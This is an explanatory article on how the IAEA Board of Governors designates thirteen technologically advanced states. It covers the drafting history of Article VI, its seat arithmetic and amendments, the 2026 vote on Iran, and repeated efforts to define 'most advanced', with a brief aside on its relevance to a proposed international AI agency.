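# Designated seats for technologically advanced states on the IAEA Board of Governors

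## What the Board of Governors decides and how states reach it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna. It helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, such as generating electricity and treating cancer, and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the United Nations in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957.

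The Board of Governors (the Board), a body of 35 states, makes most of the agency's important decisions. The outgoing Board designates 13 of these states, which it judges to be among the most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. States have argued over this arrangement since before the agency existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the argument through the IAEA's archives and ranks it among the most controversial in the drafting of the Statute and in the decades since. Members have amended the Statute three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and each time they changed Article VI, which sets the Board's composition.

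### The agency and its two governing bodies

Under its *Statute*, the IAEA may support nuclear research, broker supplies of material and equipment between members, train scientists and set safety standards. It also runs safeguards, which use inspections, cameras, seals and samples to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

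The agency has fewer members than that, with 181 in September 2026 according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Participates in Global Nuclear Forum in Vienna* (2026). A state can accept safeguards without joining, usually because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, requires it to. Safeguards decisions therefore affect some governments that have no say in who makes them.

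All the members meet once a year, normally in September, in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The General Conference may debate anything within the scope of the Statute and send recommendations to the Board. The Board acts first on most matters of substance, so the General Conference has less power than the report on allAfrica suggests in describing it as the agency's principal policymaking forum. It can admit a new member only on the Board's recommendation. It can approve the budget that the Board proposes or return it with comments, but it cannot write its own. It confirms the Director General, the agency's chief executive, after the Board has chosen one. It has more power over the Board's membership and the Statute, because it elects 22 of the Board's members and no amendment to the Statute can pass without its approval by a two-thirds majority.

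Mayhew recounts that many states in the twelve-nation group that worked on the draft Statute in 1956 wanted the General Conference to rank above the Board. Under the final text, the Board carries out the agency's functions, "subject to its responsibilities to the General Conference".

### What the Board decides

Safeguards are the Board's most important responsibility. It approves the agency's safeguards agreements with states and the procedures for applying them, and supervises the system as a whole, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. The Board also judges the significance of the facts that inspectors and the Director General establish about a country.

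Article XII of the Statute sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It can also reduce the agency's assistance to that state and ask for the return of material and equipment. The agency has few other ways to compel a state. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, so governments fight over whether the Board should send it a report.

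The Board also sets the amount of the budget by a two-thirds majority before the budget goes to the General Conference. Most other decisions need only a simple majority of the members present and voting. The Board appoints the Director General, who serves for four years under its authority and control. According to the IAEA's outline, *Board of Governors*, it also considers applications for membership and approves the publication of safety standards. When a member asks for the agency's help with a nuclear project, such as a supply of fissionable material, the Board considers the request, including whether the project is useful and technically feasible.

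The Board generally meets five times a year, in sessions closed to the press. The agenda for its session of 18–20 November 2026 included safeguards in Iran and North Korea, nuclear safety in Ukraine, and naval nuclear propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea, according to *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026), a preview by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Brazil had won an elected seat two months earlier, so it had a vote on the Board that was discussing its naval reactors.

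### The vote on Iran in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for breaching its safeguards obligations, the first such report in twenty years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution. It passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

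After years of considering the dispute, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of it survives.

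On 10 June 2026 the Board told Iran to account for that stock, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). By September the majority had grown by two, and the same three states were still opposed. (Accounts of the sequence differ. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, apparently running the two June resolutions together.)

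Iran's ambassador spoke against the September resolution at the Board, but Iran held no seat and could not vote. Members that abstained lowered the number of votes needed to pass it, because only votes for and against count towards the majority. With eight states abstaining, 14 of the 26 votes cast would have been enough.

The effect of such a vote depends on the Security Council. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused. The Arms Control Association considers similar Council action unlikely now because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto action in the Council. Both governments still joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis".

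A seat also gives a state greater access to the agency's information. In November 2026 Iran complained that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found at the bombed sites, with no guarantee that it would not use the information for further attacks. In a joint statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, the four Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling.

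### Two routes to a seat

Article VI offers a state two ways onto the Board.

One way states reach the Board is by designation. Each year, at least sixty days before the General Conference opens, the outgoing Board designates the ten members it judges "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", taking into account their production of source materials (uranium, thorium and their ores and compounds). It then adds the most advanced state from each region not represented among the ten, which in current practice brings the total to thirteen. A designated seat lasts one year, and the Board may designate the same state again the next year.

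States can also reach the Board through election by the General Conference, which fills 22 seats, eleven each September, for two-year terms. Twenty of these seats belong to particular areas of the world, and groups of areas share the remaining two. A state finishing a term in one of the twenty cannot be re-elected in the same category for the next term.

The areas matter to both routes. Article VI names eight, here in alphabetical order:

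- Africa
- Eastern Europe
- Far East
- Latin America
- Middle East and South Asia
- North America
- South East Asia and the Pacific
- Western Europe

Designated and elected members each have one vote, but designated states serve on the Board more often. The thirteen designated states make up about 7% of the agency's members and hold 37% of the Board's seats. If the other 168 members took turns filling the eleven seats that come free each year, each would be elected about once every fifteen years. Actual waiting times vary considerably because the areas differ in size and number of seats.

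When all 35 members vote, an ordinary decision needs 18 votes, so the 22 elected members could pass one on their own but the 13 designated members could not. The budget needs 24 votes when all members vote, two more than the elected members have. In practice, neither group votes as a bloc. All four governments that proposed the September 2026 resolution on Iran held designated seats, as did two of its three opponents, Russia and China. The third opponent, Niger, held an elected seat.

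### Who sits on the Board in 2026–27

The General Conference elected eleven new members to the Board on 17 September 2026, according to *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. They joined the eleven elected a year earlier, whose terms run until September 2027 (IAEA, 2025). The Board had designated its other members for 2026–27 in June. The designated row below comes from the previous year's notice to the General Conference, the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), and differs from the present thirteen by at least one state.

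| Route to the Board | Term | States |
|---|---|---|
| Designated (13), as named for 2025–26 | One year | Australia, Brazil (now elected), Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Elected in September 2025 (11) | Until September 2027 | Belgium, Chile, Jordan, Lithuania, Niger, Peru, the Philippines, Portugal, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Togo |
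| Elected in September 2026 (11) | Until September 2028 | Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia, Sweden |

Brazil, which held a designated seat in 2025–26, has now moved to an elected one, leaving Latin America's designated seat to another state. That state is probably Argentina, with which Brazil has long alternated.

Russia kept its designated seat despite an objection from the European Union, because designation under Article VI depends on a state's technology, not its conduct. At the June 2026 meeting, the European Union (2026) took note of the designations and acknowledged that they rested on Article VI, but called it unacceptable that a designated member "continues to violate the sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity" of another member of the agency, meaning Ukraine.

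People planning an international AI agency look at this rule because they face a similar problem. A few states are home to most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The agency would have little to inspect without those states, but other governments would have little reason to trust it if those states ran it alone. Article VI is a working example of a rule that guarantees technological leaders a place while keeping them a minority with one vote each.

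## How the outgoing Board designates thirteen members

The sitting Board designates certain states to serve on the next Board. The General Conference has no part in this decision and cannot reject or replace a designated state. It votes on the elected seats only after the Board has made its choice.

Every designation lapses after a year, and the Board may then choose another state. South Africa, for example, lost its seat in 1977 and regained it only in 1995, according to David Fischer, who wrote the agency's official history. Some diplomats call designated seats permanent, and Mayhew found that a few already did so while drafting the Statute, but the description is legally wrong. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council keep their seats because the UN Charter names them, whereas Article VI.A.1 of the Statute, the paragraph on designation, names no state.

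Unlike a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, a designated seat carries no veto. The thirteen designated members could block a budget by voting together, but so could any twelve members of the Board.

Article VI does not bar the sitting designated members from voting on the designations, so most of them help to choose themselves. If every member votes, however, they need the support of at least five elected members.

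The sixty-day deadline for designation helps the General Conference, which must elect members with a view to equitable representation on the Board as a whole. Delegates can judge that only if they know which states already have seats. The designated and newly elected states begin their terms when the session ends.

### How ten becomes thirteen

The Board adds the most advanced member from each area not represented among the ten, so every area has at least one designated member, however far its leading state lags behind the rest of the world. A state whose area is already represented can be left out even if its nuclear industry is larger than that of a state added for another area.

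The number thirteen appears nowhere in this rule. If the ten lie in A of the eight areas, the Board has to add one state for each of the other 8 − A:

Designated members = 10 + (8 − A)

When the ten lie in five areas, three areas remain, and the total is 10 + 3 = 13. The designations for 2025–26 fit this case. Two of the thirteen were in North America (Canada and the United States), four in Western Europe (Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands) and two in the Far East (China and Japan). Russia and India would bring that to ten states in five areas, and Australia, Brazil and South Africa would then hold the seats for the other three areas.

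This allocation is a reconstruction. Mayhew notes that 1957 was the only year in which the Board's memorandum to the General Conference distinguished the states it ranked among the world's most advanced from those it had added for their areas. In the reconstruction, Russia or India could trade places with Australia, Brazil or South Africa without changing the result, because each of the five is the only designated state in its area.

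If all ten lay in North America, Western Europe and the Far East, A would be three. The Board would have to add five states, for a total of 15. As the number of elected seats is fixed at 22, the whole Board would grow from 35 members to 37 without any amendment. In principle the designated total could be anything from 10, if the ten covered every area, to 17, if they all lay in one. (The 1999 amendment would replace this variable total with a fixed 18, but it is not in force.)

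The formula also gives few states reason to reopen the ranking. If the Board replaced the Netherlands with Australia among the ten, the ten would lie in six areas, only Latin America and Africa would need an extra seat, and the total would fall to twelve. The Netherlands would lose its seat, and Australia would gain nothing because it had a seat anyway.

The same arithmetic works for the Board of 1973, when the rule began with nine states instead of ten. The Board designated twelve members: two in North America, four in Western Europe and one in each of the other six areas. Six of the nine must have come from North America and Western Europe, and the other three from three other areas. The nine therefore lay in five areas, and 9 + (8 − 5) = 12.

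People involved in the negotiations knew from the start that the Board's size could change. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked for the American negotiator, pointed out in *Atoms for Peace* that the original Board would have 23 members only as long as its five leading states covered three areas.

### The drafts of 1955 and 1956

The first American outline of the agency, which Washington sent to Moscow in March 1954, already provided that the main contributors would sit on the Board. Eight states then worked out a full draft: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal, South Africa and the United States. Their text of August 1955 proposed a Board of sixteen:

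- five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissionable material (chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium)
- five seats for the principal producers and contributors of source materials
- six seats for states elected by the General Conference

Eight producers were to share the second group of seats. Fischer explains that the drafters had to name them, partly because some uranium production figures were still secret and partly because political balance required including certain states. Israel commented that no major international organization chose its governing body by such a tortuous method.

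The negotiators had also considered permanent seats for the leading atomic powers. Bechhoefer and Stein report that the negotiators gave up the idea because they could not devise lasting criteria. In July 1955 the Soviet Union was still insisting that no state should have a privileged position in the agency, but by October it was asking for permanent seats on the Board for the permanent members of the Security Council, including itself.

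Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union joined the original eight for a meeting in Washington from February to April 1956, where the Indian delegation proposed the formula that the Board still uses. It gave seats to the five most advanced states in the world and to the most advanced state in each area that had none of the five. The text named no states, but according to Fischer everyone understood which ones were intended. The five were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Brazil would represent Latin America, India South Asia, Japan the Far East, Australia South East Asia and the Pacific, and South Africa what was then a single area of Africa and the Middle East.

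The twelve states added three more designated seats to these ten, two for producers of source materials and one for a supplier of technical assistance. They also added ten elected seats, bringing the total to 23.

The formula favoured the twelve states that drafted it. Nine of them could expect to sit on the Board continuously, and the other three (Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Portugal) every second year. Only two states outside the group, Japan and Poland, received comparable treatment. A group containing both superpowers and the main uranium producers would have dominated almost any list of advanced states, so this result does not show that the formula was a bad one. It does mean that the formula owed as much to which states drafted it as to any theory of technological merit.

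The conference that adopted the Statute in New York in the autumn of 1956 did not change the formula. Five proposed amendments would have changed the Board's composition or how states got seats on it, but none passed. The twelve states that had drafted the text defended it as a compromise that would collapse if any part were changed. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, said his government disliked parts of the arrangement but accepted it because it came from "give and take on all sides". Delegates approved Article VI by 71 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. As a concession to the critics, the conference agreed that members could later call for a general review of the Statute, including the Board's composition, but a majority never asked for one.

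In 1957 there was no outgoing Board to make the first designations, so the Statute gave the task to a Preparatory Commission of eighteen states. Twelve of these states had written the draft Statute.

### Seats for uranium producers and a supplier of assistance

In the 1950s uranium was scarce, and the states that mined it had a strong case for a say in an agency meant to distribute it. Belgium, then one of the main producers, argued that without the producers "there would be no Agency". Denmark, commenting on the 1955 draft, feared a new division of nations into groups of unequal status.

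The 1957 Statute gave two seats to producers that the main rule left out, and named the four states that could hold them: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. No state could hold such a seat two years running, so the two that sat one year had to give way to the other two the next. By a further understanding, Belgium alternated with Portugal and Czechoslovakia with Poland, which kept one seat on each side of the Cold War. The lists in Mayhew's study fit this yearly alternation, with Czechoslovakia and Portugal holding the seats in both 1957 and 1963.

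One more seat went to a supplier of technical assistance, which also could not serve consecutive terms. The negotiators tacitly intended the seat to rotate among Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Sweden held it in 1957 and Norway in 1963.

In 1956 the Philippines proposed making all three of these seats elective, but did not press for a vote. The 1973 amendment abolished them. Since then, the production of source materials has counted only as one part of being "most advanced", a term the Statute leaves the Board to define.

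The same amendment raised the number of leading states from five to nine, but this produced only two more seats, which went to West Germany and Italy. The original five had covered three areas, so the Board had to add five states for the others, whereas the nine covered five areas and the Board had to add only three. Poland anticipated this in 1970 and objected to "two additional permanent seats" for Western Europe. With Czechoslovakia and Hungary, it proposed seven leading states instead of nine, but the proposal failed.

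The table shows how each Board was formed under the rule. The dates come from the IAEA's Statute, but Mayhew dates the first amendment to 20 February 1963 and the third to 1990, apparently following the agency's circulars announcing them.

| In force from | Most advanced overall | Areas they cover | Added for other areas | Source-material and assistance seats | Designated | Elected | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
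| 29 July 1957 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| 31 January 1963 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| 1 June 1973 | 9 | 5 | 3 | none | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| 28 December 1989 (applied from 1984) | 10 | 5 | 3 | none | 13 | 22 | 35 |

The number of designated members has hardly changed in seven decades, but their share of the Board has fallen. They held a majority until 1973, with 13 of 23 seats and then 13 of 25, and could have chosen the next year's designated members without any votes from elected members. The 1973 amendment cut their share to 35%, mostly by adding ten elected seats.

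### China's seat in 1984

China became a member of the agency on 1 January 1984. It had nuclear weapons and was plainly a candidate for designation, but the rule allowed for only nine leading states. If the Board had kept both that number and its usual reading of the rule, China could have gained a seat only by replacing a state that already had one.

The Board avoided the problem by proposing to raise the number from nine to ten. On 6 June 1984 it unanimously recommended that the General Conference make this change in both places where "nine" appeared, according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1984). Twenty-one states sponsored the text, including China itself, the United States, the Soviet Union, Nigeria and Pakistan. Two days later Tunisia's governor said the Board had decided this "unanimously and even without any discussion". African and Asian states had by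 then spent seven years asking for more elected seats, and several of their governors compared the handling of the two requests.

The General Conference approved the change on 27 September 1984, but an amendment comes into force only when two-thirds of the members have formally accepted it. That took more than five years. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1990) gives the date of entry into force as 28 December 1989. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* record China as a member of the Board without interruption since 1984, so it held a thirteenth designated seat for five years while the Statute still read "nine".

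Board records in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1984) show that Belgium's governor welcomed the decision and said that it rested on "a liberal interpretation of the Statute". He did not say what the interpretation was, but the arithmetic suggests one that would have been consistent with the text. On the 1973 pattern, two North American states, four West European states, the Soviet Union, Japan and China make nine, and they lie in only four areas. The Board would then have had to add four states for the unrepresented areas instead of three, bringing the total to thirteen. India would have kept its place on the Board by moving from the leading group to the seat for its area. The Board may not have reasoned this way, but it could have, because it no longer published which states belonged to which group.

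China's entry was easy because no other state lost its seat. Some governments later hoped to add seats in the same way. According to a 1995 IAEA report, five delegations in a working group that year supported two more places among the leading states, for South Korea and Ukraine, and an extra designated seat for five of the areas to share. None of the ideas before the group won wide support, and there are still ten places for leading states.

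### Redesignation and rotation

The Board designates members every year and nearly always chooses the same states. The thirteen for 2025–26 included all ten states that it ranked in 1957 as the most advanced in the world or in their area, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union. The other three were China, Germany and the Netherlands. In 1969 the United States acknowledged that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members". In the same debate, Pakistan proposed that if there had to be permanent seats, they should go openly to the states with nuclear weapons, but the proposal found little support.

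The rule then produced ten seats of this kind, so the American delegate may have reached eleven by counting both Argentina and Brazil, which share the Latin American seat. In 1957 Brazil was designated and Argentina elected. In 1963 Argentina had the designated seat and Brazil an elected one, and by 1973 they had switched back.

The Statute bars consecutive elected terms but lets a state move between an elected seat and a designated one, so two states that trade places can both sit on the Board without a break. If the pattern holds, Argentina will need two designations in a row to cover Brazil's current elected term.

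Under Article VI, the designated seat belongs to the most advanced state in the area. Argentina and Brazil alternate in the seat, probably because they are close enough in nuclear technology for the Board to accept either and let them decide between themselves. The technological lead is unlikely to change hands in time with the elections. The Board can leave the choice to them because the Statute does not require it to give reasons.

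In Western Europe, Britain, France and Germany were designated both in 1973 and for 2025–26, but the fourth seat had passed from Italy to the Netherlands. These two lists show that no state holds that seat permanently, but not how often it changes hands. Spain complained in a memorandum to the Board, reproduced in a 1983 IAEA report, that the number of designated seats and the "established practice relating to designation" offered no solution for West European states that were equally advanced.

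The 1973 amendment made it harder for some West European states to get a seat. Belgium and Portugal had each been on the Board every second year as uranium producers, and the Nordic states had taken turns in the assistance seat. After the amendment, they all had to compete for the fourth designated seat or wait for election. Belgium's governor said in 1984 that West European states with advanced nuclear industries were waiting five years or more to be elected. Spain in 1985 and Italy in 1986 proposed giving Western Europe seven designated seats, but neither proposal passed.

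### The case for reserving seats

Supporters of designation in the 1950s rarely set out their argument in full. Put together from the negotiations, it runs as follows:

1. The agency cannot do its work without nuclear materials and expertise that only a few states have.
2. These states are free to withhold them, so the agency needs their consent.
3. They will not consent unless they can count on a voice in the agency's decisions.
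4. Elections cannot guarantee them one, because most of the voters are states that expect to receive more than they give.
5. The agency should therefore reserve seats for them.

The first two premises were sound when the negotiators relied on them. Bechhoefer and Stein counted four substantial producers of fissionable material: the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union. Most prospective members had neither technical skills nor uranium. The Statute lets members offer materials on terms agreed with the agency but does not require them to offer any. A supplier that disliked the terms could deal directly with the country that wanted the material.

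The third premise is a judgment about what governments would accept, and the negotiating record supports it. Fischer writes that states wanted a lasting place on the Board because its decisions seemed likely to be vital to their growing nuclear programmes. But states with small programmes that were about to accept inspections had the same reason to want a place, so it explains the leading states' demand for seats better than it justifies giving them priority.

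The argument also does not cover the seats for areas, which met a different need, securing the consent of the other states. In 1969 the Italian delegation said, in substance, that the philosophy of the Statute was to combine geographical representation with the "direct and continuous" involvement of the most advanced states, and India agreed.

The premise about materials has weakened since the agency was founded. The founders expected the agency to act as a bank for nuclear fuel, but Fischer records that few of its projects involved significant quantities. Most countries found it simpler to buy fuel from the manufacturer. Since 1970 the agency has mainly applied safeguards under agreements that the NPT requires.

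The premise about consent has held up better. All five permanent members of the Security Council, which receives the Board's reports of non-compliance, hold designated seats. Without them, the Board would send its findings to governments that had taken no part in them. Governments that take part may still disagree, as when Russia and China voted against the report on Iran.

Another weakness, present from the beginning, is that the rule rewards states for what they are capable of, although the argument for it is about what they contribute. The 1955 draft reserved seats for actual contributors, but the twelve states dropped that condition in 1956. At the New York conference, Denmark and Iran tried to restore part of it with an amendment that would have required the Board to take contributions into account. Denmark's delegate said that nobody present would want an advanced state to keep its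 seat if it refused to contribute. South Africa's delegate replied that it would be difficult to value contributions, or even to decide what counted as one. Denmark and Iran withdrew the amendment, and a state can still hold a designated seat without giving the agency anything beyond its membership dues.

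## What "most advanced" has meant and the attempts to define it

The Statute does not define "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", beyond specifying that it includes the production of source materials. It leaves open whether a country is advanced because of the reactors it runs, the reactors it can build, the science it does or the uranium it mines, and how to weigh these against each other. Governments have proposed answers since 1956, but the Board has never adopted a binding one.

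### Proposals for a measurable test

In 1956, before the Statute existed, Egypt argued, according to Mayhew, that states claiming a seat on the basis of superiority in atomic energy should have to prove that superiority. The negotiators added no such requirement, but it would have made little difference at the time because nobody disputed which five states led the world.

The ranking of states below the top became harder to judge as more countries built reactors. In 1969 Belgium argued that the Board should consider installed generating capacity and the fuel cycle (the chain of processes from mining uranium to disposing of spent fuel) as well as general technological advancement. It proposed three categories of seats, based on installed capacity, fuel-cycle activity, and a state's "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology". An outsider could have checked the first two against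 figures, but the third was loose enough to admit almost any country with a research programme, so the problem of definition remained there.

Spain went further in 1982, proposing to give designated seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, based on figures that the agency had verified. This definition would have left nothing for the Board to judge. Spain tied the number of seats to the size of the agency's membership, and expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987.

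Spain's test is weak because capacity measures what a country operates, which can differ a good deal from what it knows how to do. The United Arab Emirates now has nearly as much nuclear capacity as Britain, but it bought its four reactors from South Korea. Britain has designed its own reactors, enriches uranium and reprocessed spent fuel for decades. A ranking by capacity also leaves out source materials, which Article VI mentions explicitly.

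In 1988 an informal working group chaired by Brazil tried several measures side by side. It modelled how the Board's seats would be shared out on six different bases:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- the production of source materials
- assessed contributions to the agency's budget

Power, research and source materials measure advancement, while the other three measure size or money. The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor as the 'touchstone'" for an ideal Board. That conclusion was about the make-up of the Board as a whole, so it does not rule out ranking individual states by a single factor. But such a ranking has the same difficulty, because states that would gain from one measure would lose from another.

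### Points systems

Some experts had already tried to combine several factors into a score. Three of them, Goldschmidt, Haefele and Marshall, made an assessment in 1977, and in 1989 another three, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, extended it into a set of evaluation criteria. Belgium brought the later version to other members' attention in 1995, and the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) reproduces it. Assessors were to give each country a mark of up to 7 on each of seven items, then multiply the mark by the item's weight:

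- nuclear energy production and industrial capability: 7
- fuel cycle: 7
- nuclear safety and radiation protection: 5
- nuclear research: 5
- contribution to international collaboration: 3
- other applications, such as medicine and agriculture: 3
- production of natural uranium: 1

Total score = sum of (weight × mark)

The weights add up to 31, so the maximum score was 7 × 31 = 217. Energy production and the fuel cycle together made up 45% of the maximum. Uranium mining, the one activity that Article VI singles out, made up 3%, or 7 points.

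The scheme was less impartial than its arithmetic suggests, because its designers took into account suggestions from countries that were competing for designation. They also advised treating countries with similar totals as equal. The scheme could therefore rule out a weak candidate, but the Board would still have had to decide a close contest.

The Philippines put forward a different list in April 1995. Carlito Aleta, the director of its nuclear research institute, proposed thirteen unweighted criteria, ten for a country's nuclear infrastructure and three for its record as a member of the agency. He accepted that making nuclear weapons takes great technical skill, but he left that ability out because the agency deals with peaceful uses. He also wrote that countries that did not comply with agreements such as the NPT should not count as advanced. The Philippine governor wanted only parties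 to the NPT or a comparable arrangement to sit on the Board.

These conditions make the test partly about conduct. If the governor's condition had been applied strictly, India would probably have lost its designated seat, because it has never joined the NPT.

The states discussing Article VI in 1995 found both papers useful but could not agree on any of the criteria in them. They recommended that the Board continue designating members "in alphabetical order" for the time being. The phrase presumably refers to how the Board lists its choices, which avoids showing how they rank.

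### The criteria and indicators of 1995–99

On 16 June 1995 the Board agreed that an expert group open to all members should examine criteria for designation. Two Japanese ambassadors, Akao and then Ikeda, chaired the consultations. By 1997 the group had produced a list of criteria and indicators under seven headings. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) gives the full list. The list remains the most thorough attempt to define "most advanced", and Mayhew found that nobody has tried anything comparable since.

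The group gave each indicator one of three marks. A round bullet meant the indicator could be defined and counted, if the statistics existed. A triangle meant assessors could answer yes or no, or use some other grade. A diamond meant the indicator would be hard to evaluate as it stood. The table shows how many indicators received each mark.

| Heading | Sample indicators | Countable | Gradable | Hard to measure |
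|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors; total generating capacity; ability to design and build reactors | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Source material and the fuel cycle | Uranium production; enrichment capacity; storage for spent fuel | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Radiation protection and nuclear safety | Independent regulator; trained personnel | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Research and development | Research budget as a share of national product; patents; researchers with doctorates | 4 | 2 | 0 |
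| Nuclear applications | Production of radioisotopes; uses in medicine, farming and industry | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Contribution to international collaboration | Foreign trainees received; experts lent to the agency; payments to the agency (?) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation (?) | Membership of the NPT; commitment to universal nuclear disarmament | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| All headings | | 36 | 33 | 2 |

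About half of the 71 indicators are countable. Most of the others record whether a country has a capability, not how good it is. A small reprocessing plant and a large one would both qualify as "capability for reprocessing", although a separate indicator counts the tonnes reprocessed each year. Nuclear safety has no countable indicator, so a country could show that it had a regulator but not that its reactors had run without accidents.

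The list also gives credit for enrichment and reprocessing, the two steps in the fuel cycle that can yield material for a bomb. When the Board debated the list in September 1999, Mexico expressed concern that some indicators related to materials and processes "which could lead to non-peaceful uses of nuclear energy", according to the draft record in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999).

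### The two disputed criteria

The group itself put the question marks in the table beside financial contributions to the agency and the whole heading on safeguards and non-proliferation, because its members disagreed about whether these criteria belonged on the list.

The United States had already argued in 1977 that financial support for the agency should count alongside geography in deciding the Board's composition, but it had dropped the argument by 1983. In 1999 Brazil questioned whether the financial criterion was useful, while the African Group accepted every item on the list, including those with question marks.

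India led the opposition to the non-proliferation heading. Its governor told the Board that the Statute refers to "safeguarded worldwide disarmament", not to non-proliferation, and that the agency is not the secretariat of the NPT. Israel, also outside the treaty, objected that both disputed criteria were inconsistent with Article VI, under which the only test is who is most advanced in technology. China, by contrast, wanted complete commitment to non-proliferation to be a principal criterion. Cuba wanted to delete both disputed criteria and put a commitment to total nuclear disarmament first, which would have threatened the designated seats of every state with nuclear weapons.

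Most of these positions suited the governments that held them, but Israel's argument is sound as a reading of the text. Signing a treaty or paying dues does not make a country's nuclear technology more advanced. The heading would also have produced odd results, because one of its indicators is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all of a country's nuclear material under inspection. The NPT requires such agreements only of states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have narrower arrangements, so five of the most obvious candidates for designation would have scored nothing on that indicator.

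### Why the group agreed on a list but not on weights

In April 1997 the Board's chairman, Peter Walker of Canada, reported "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators, but the expert group could not agree on how much each should count.

This is probably because adding an indicator to the list harmed no state. A uranium producer could ask to include uranium production, a country with strong hospitals could ask to include nuclear medicine, and each could support the other's request. Weighting the indicators would have ranked the states, so any gain for one would have been a loss for another.

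An invented example shows how much depends on them. State A generates a great deal of nuclear power but mines no uranium. State B has no power reactors, but it mines uranium and is strong in research and training. Suppose that assessors agree on the following marks out of 7, using the items in the 1989 scheme:

| Item | Weight in 1989 | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy production and industry | 7 | 6 | 0 |
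| Fuel cycle | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| International collaboration | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Other applications | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Natural uranium | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total with the 1989 weights | | 129 | 108 |
| Total with equal weights | | 25 | 30 |

State A ranks higher under the 1989 weights, but State B does if every item counts equally. The two governments could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about which country was more advanced. Article VI does not settle the question, although it implies that source materials should count for something.

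Even within a single heading, different indicators rank states differently. The indicators for power reactors include total capacity, capacity per head and the nuclear share of electricity. The United States has the largest capacity, but France gets a far larger share of its electricity from nuclear power, about two thirds. Slovakia gets around 60% from five reactors. China has the third-largest capacity in the world, but its nuclear share is about 5%.

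Walker decided that agreement on weights was not strictly necessary and perhaps not possible, and proposed that the Board take the list as guidelines. This saved two years of work but did not settle which countries count as most advanced. With 71 indicators and no weights, a government can make a case for almost any country with a serious nuclear programme.

### Whether the Board may use the list

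The list formed a package with the amendment enlarging the Board, and two documents from September 1999 differ on whether the Board could use the list immediately or had to wait for the amendment.

When the Board opened its debate on 21 September, the chairman, Miroslav Gregorič of Slovenia, said he understood that there was no objection to using the list as guidelines even before an amendment took effect. But paragraph 17 of the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1999), the Board's report to the General Conference five days later, records the understanding that the Board would start using the list only once the amendment was in force.

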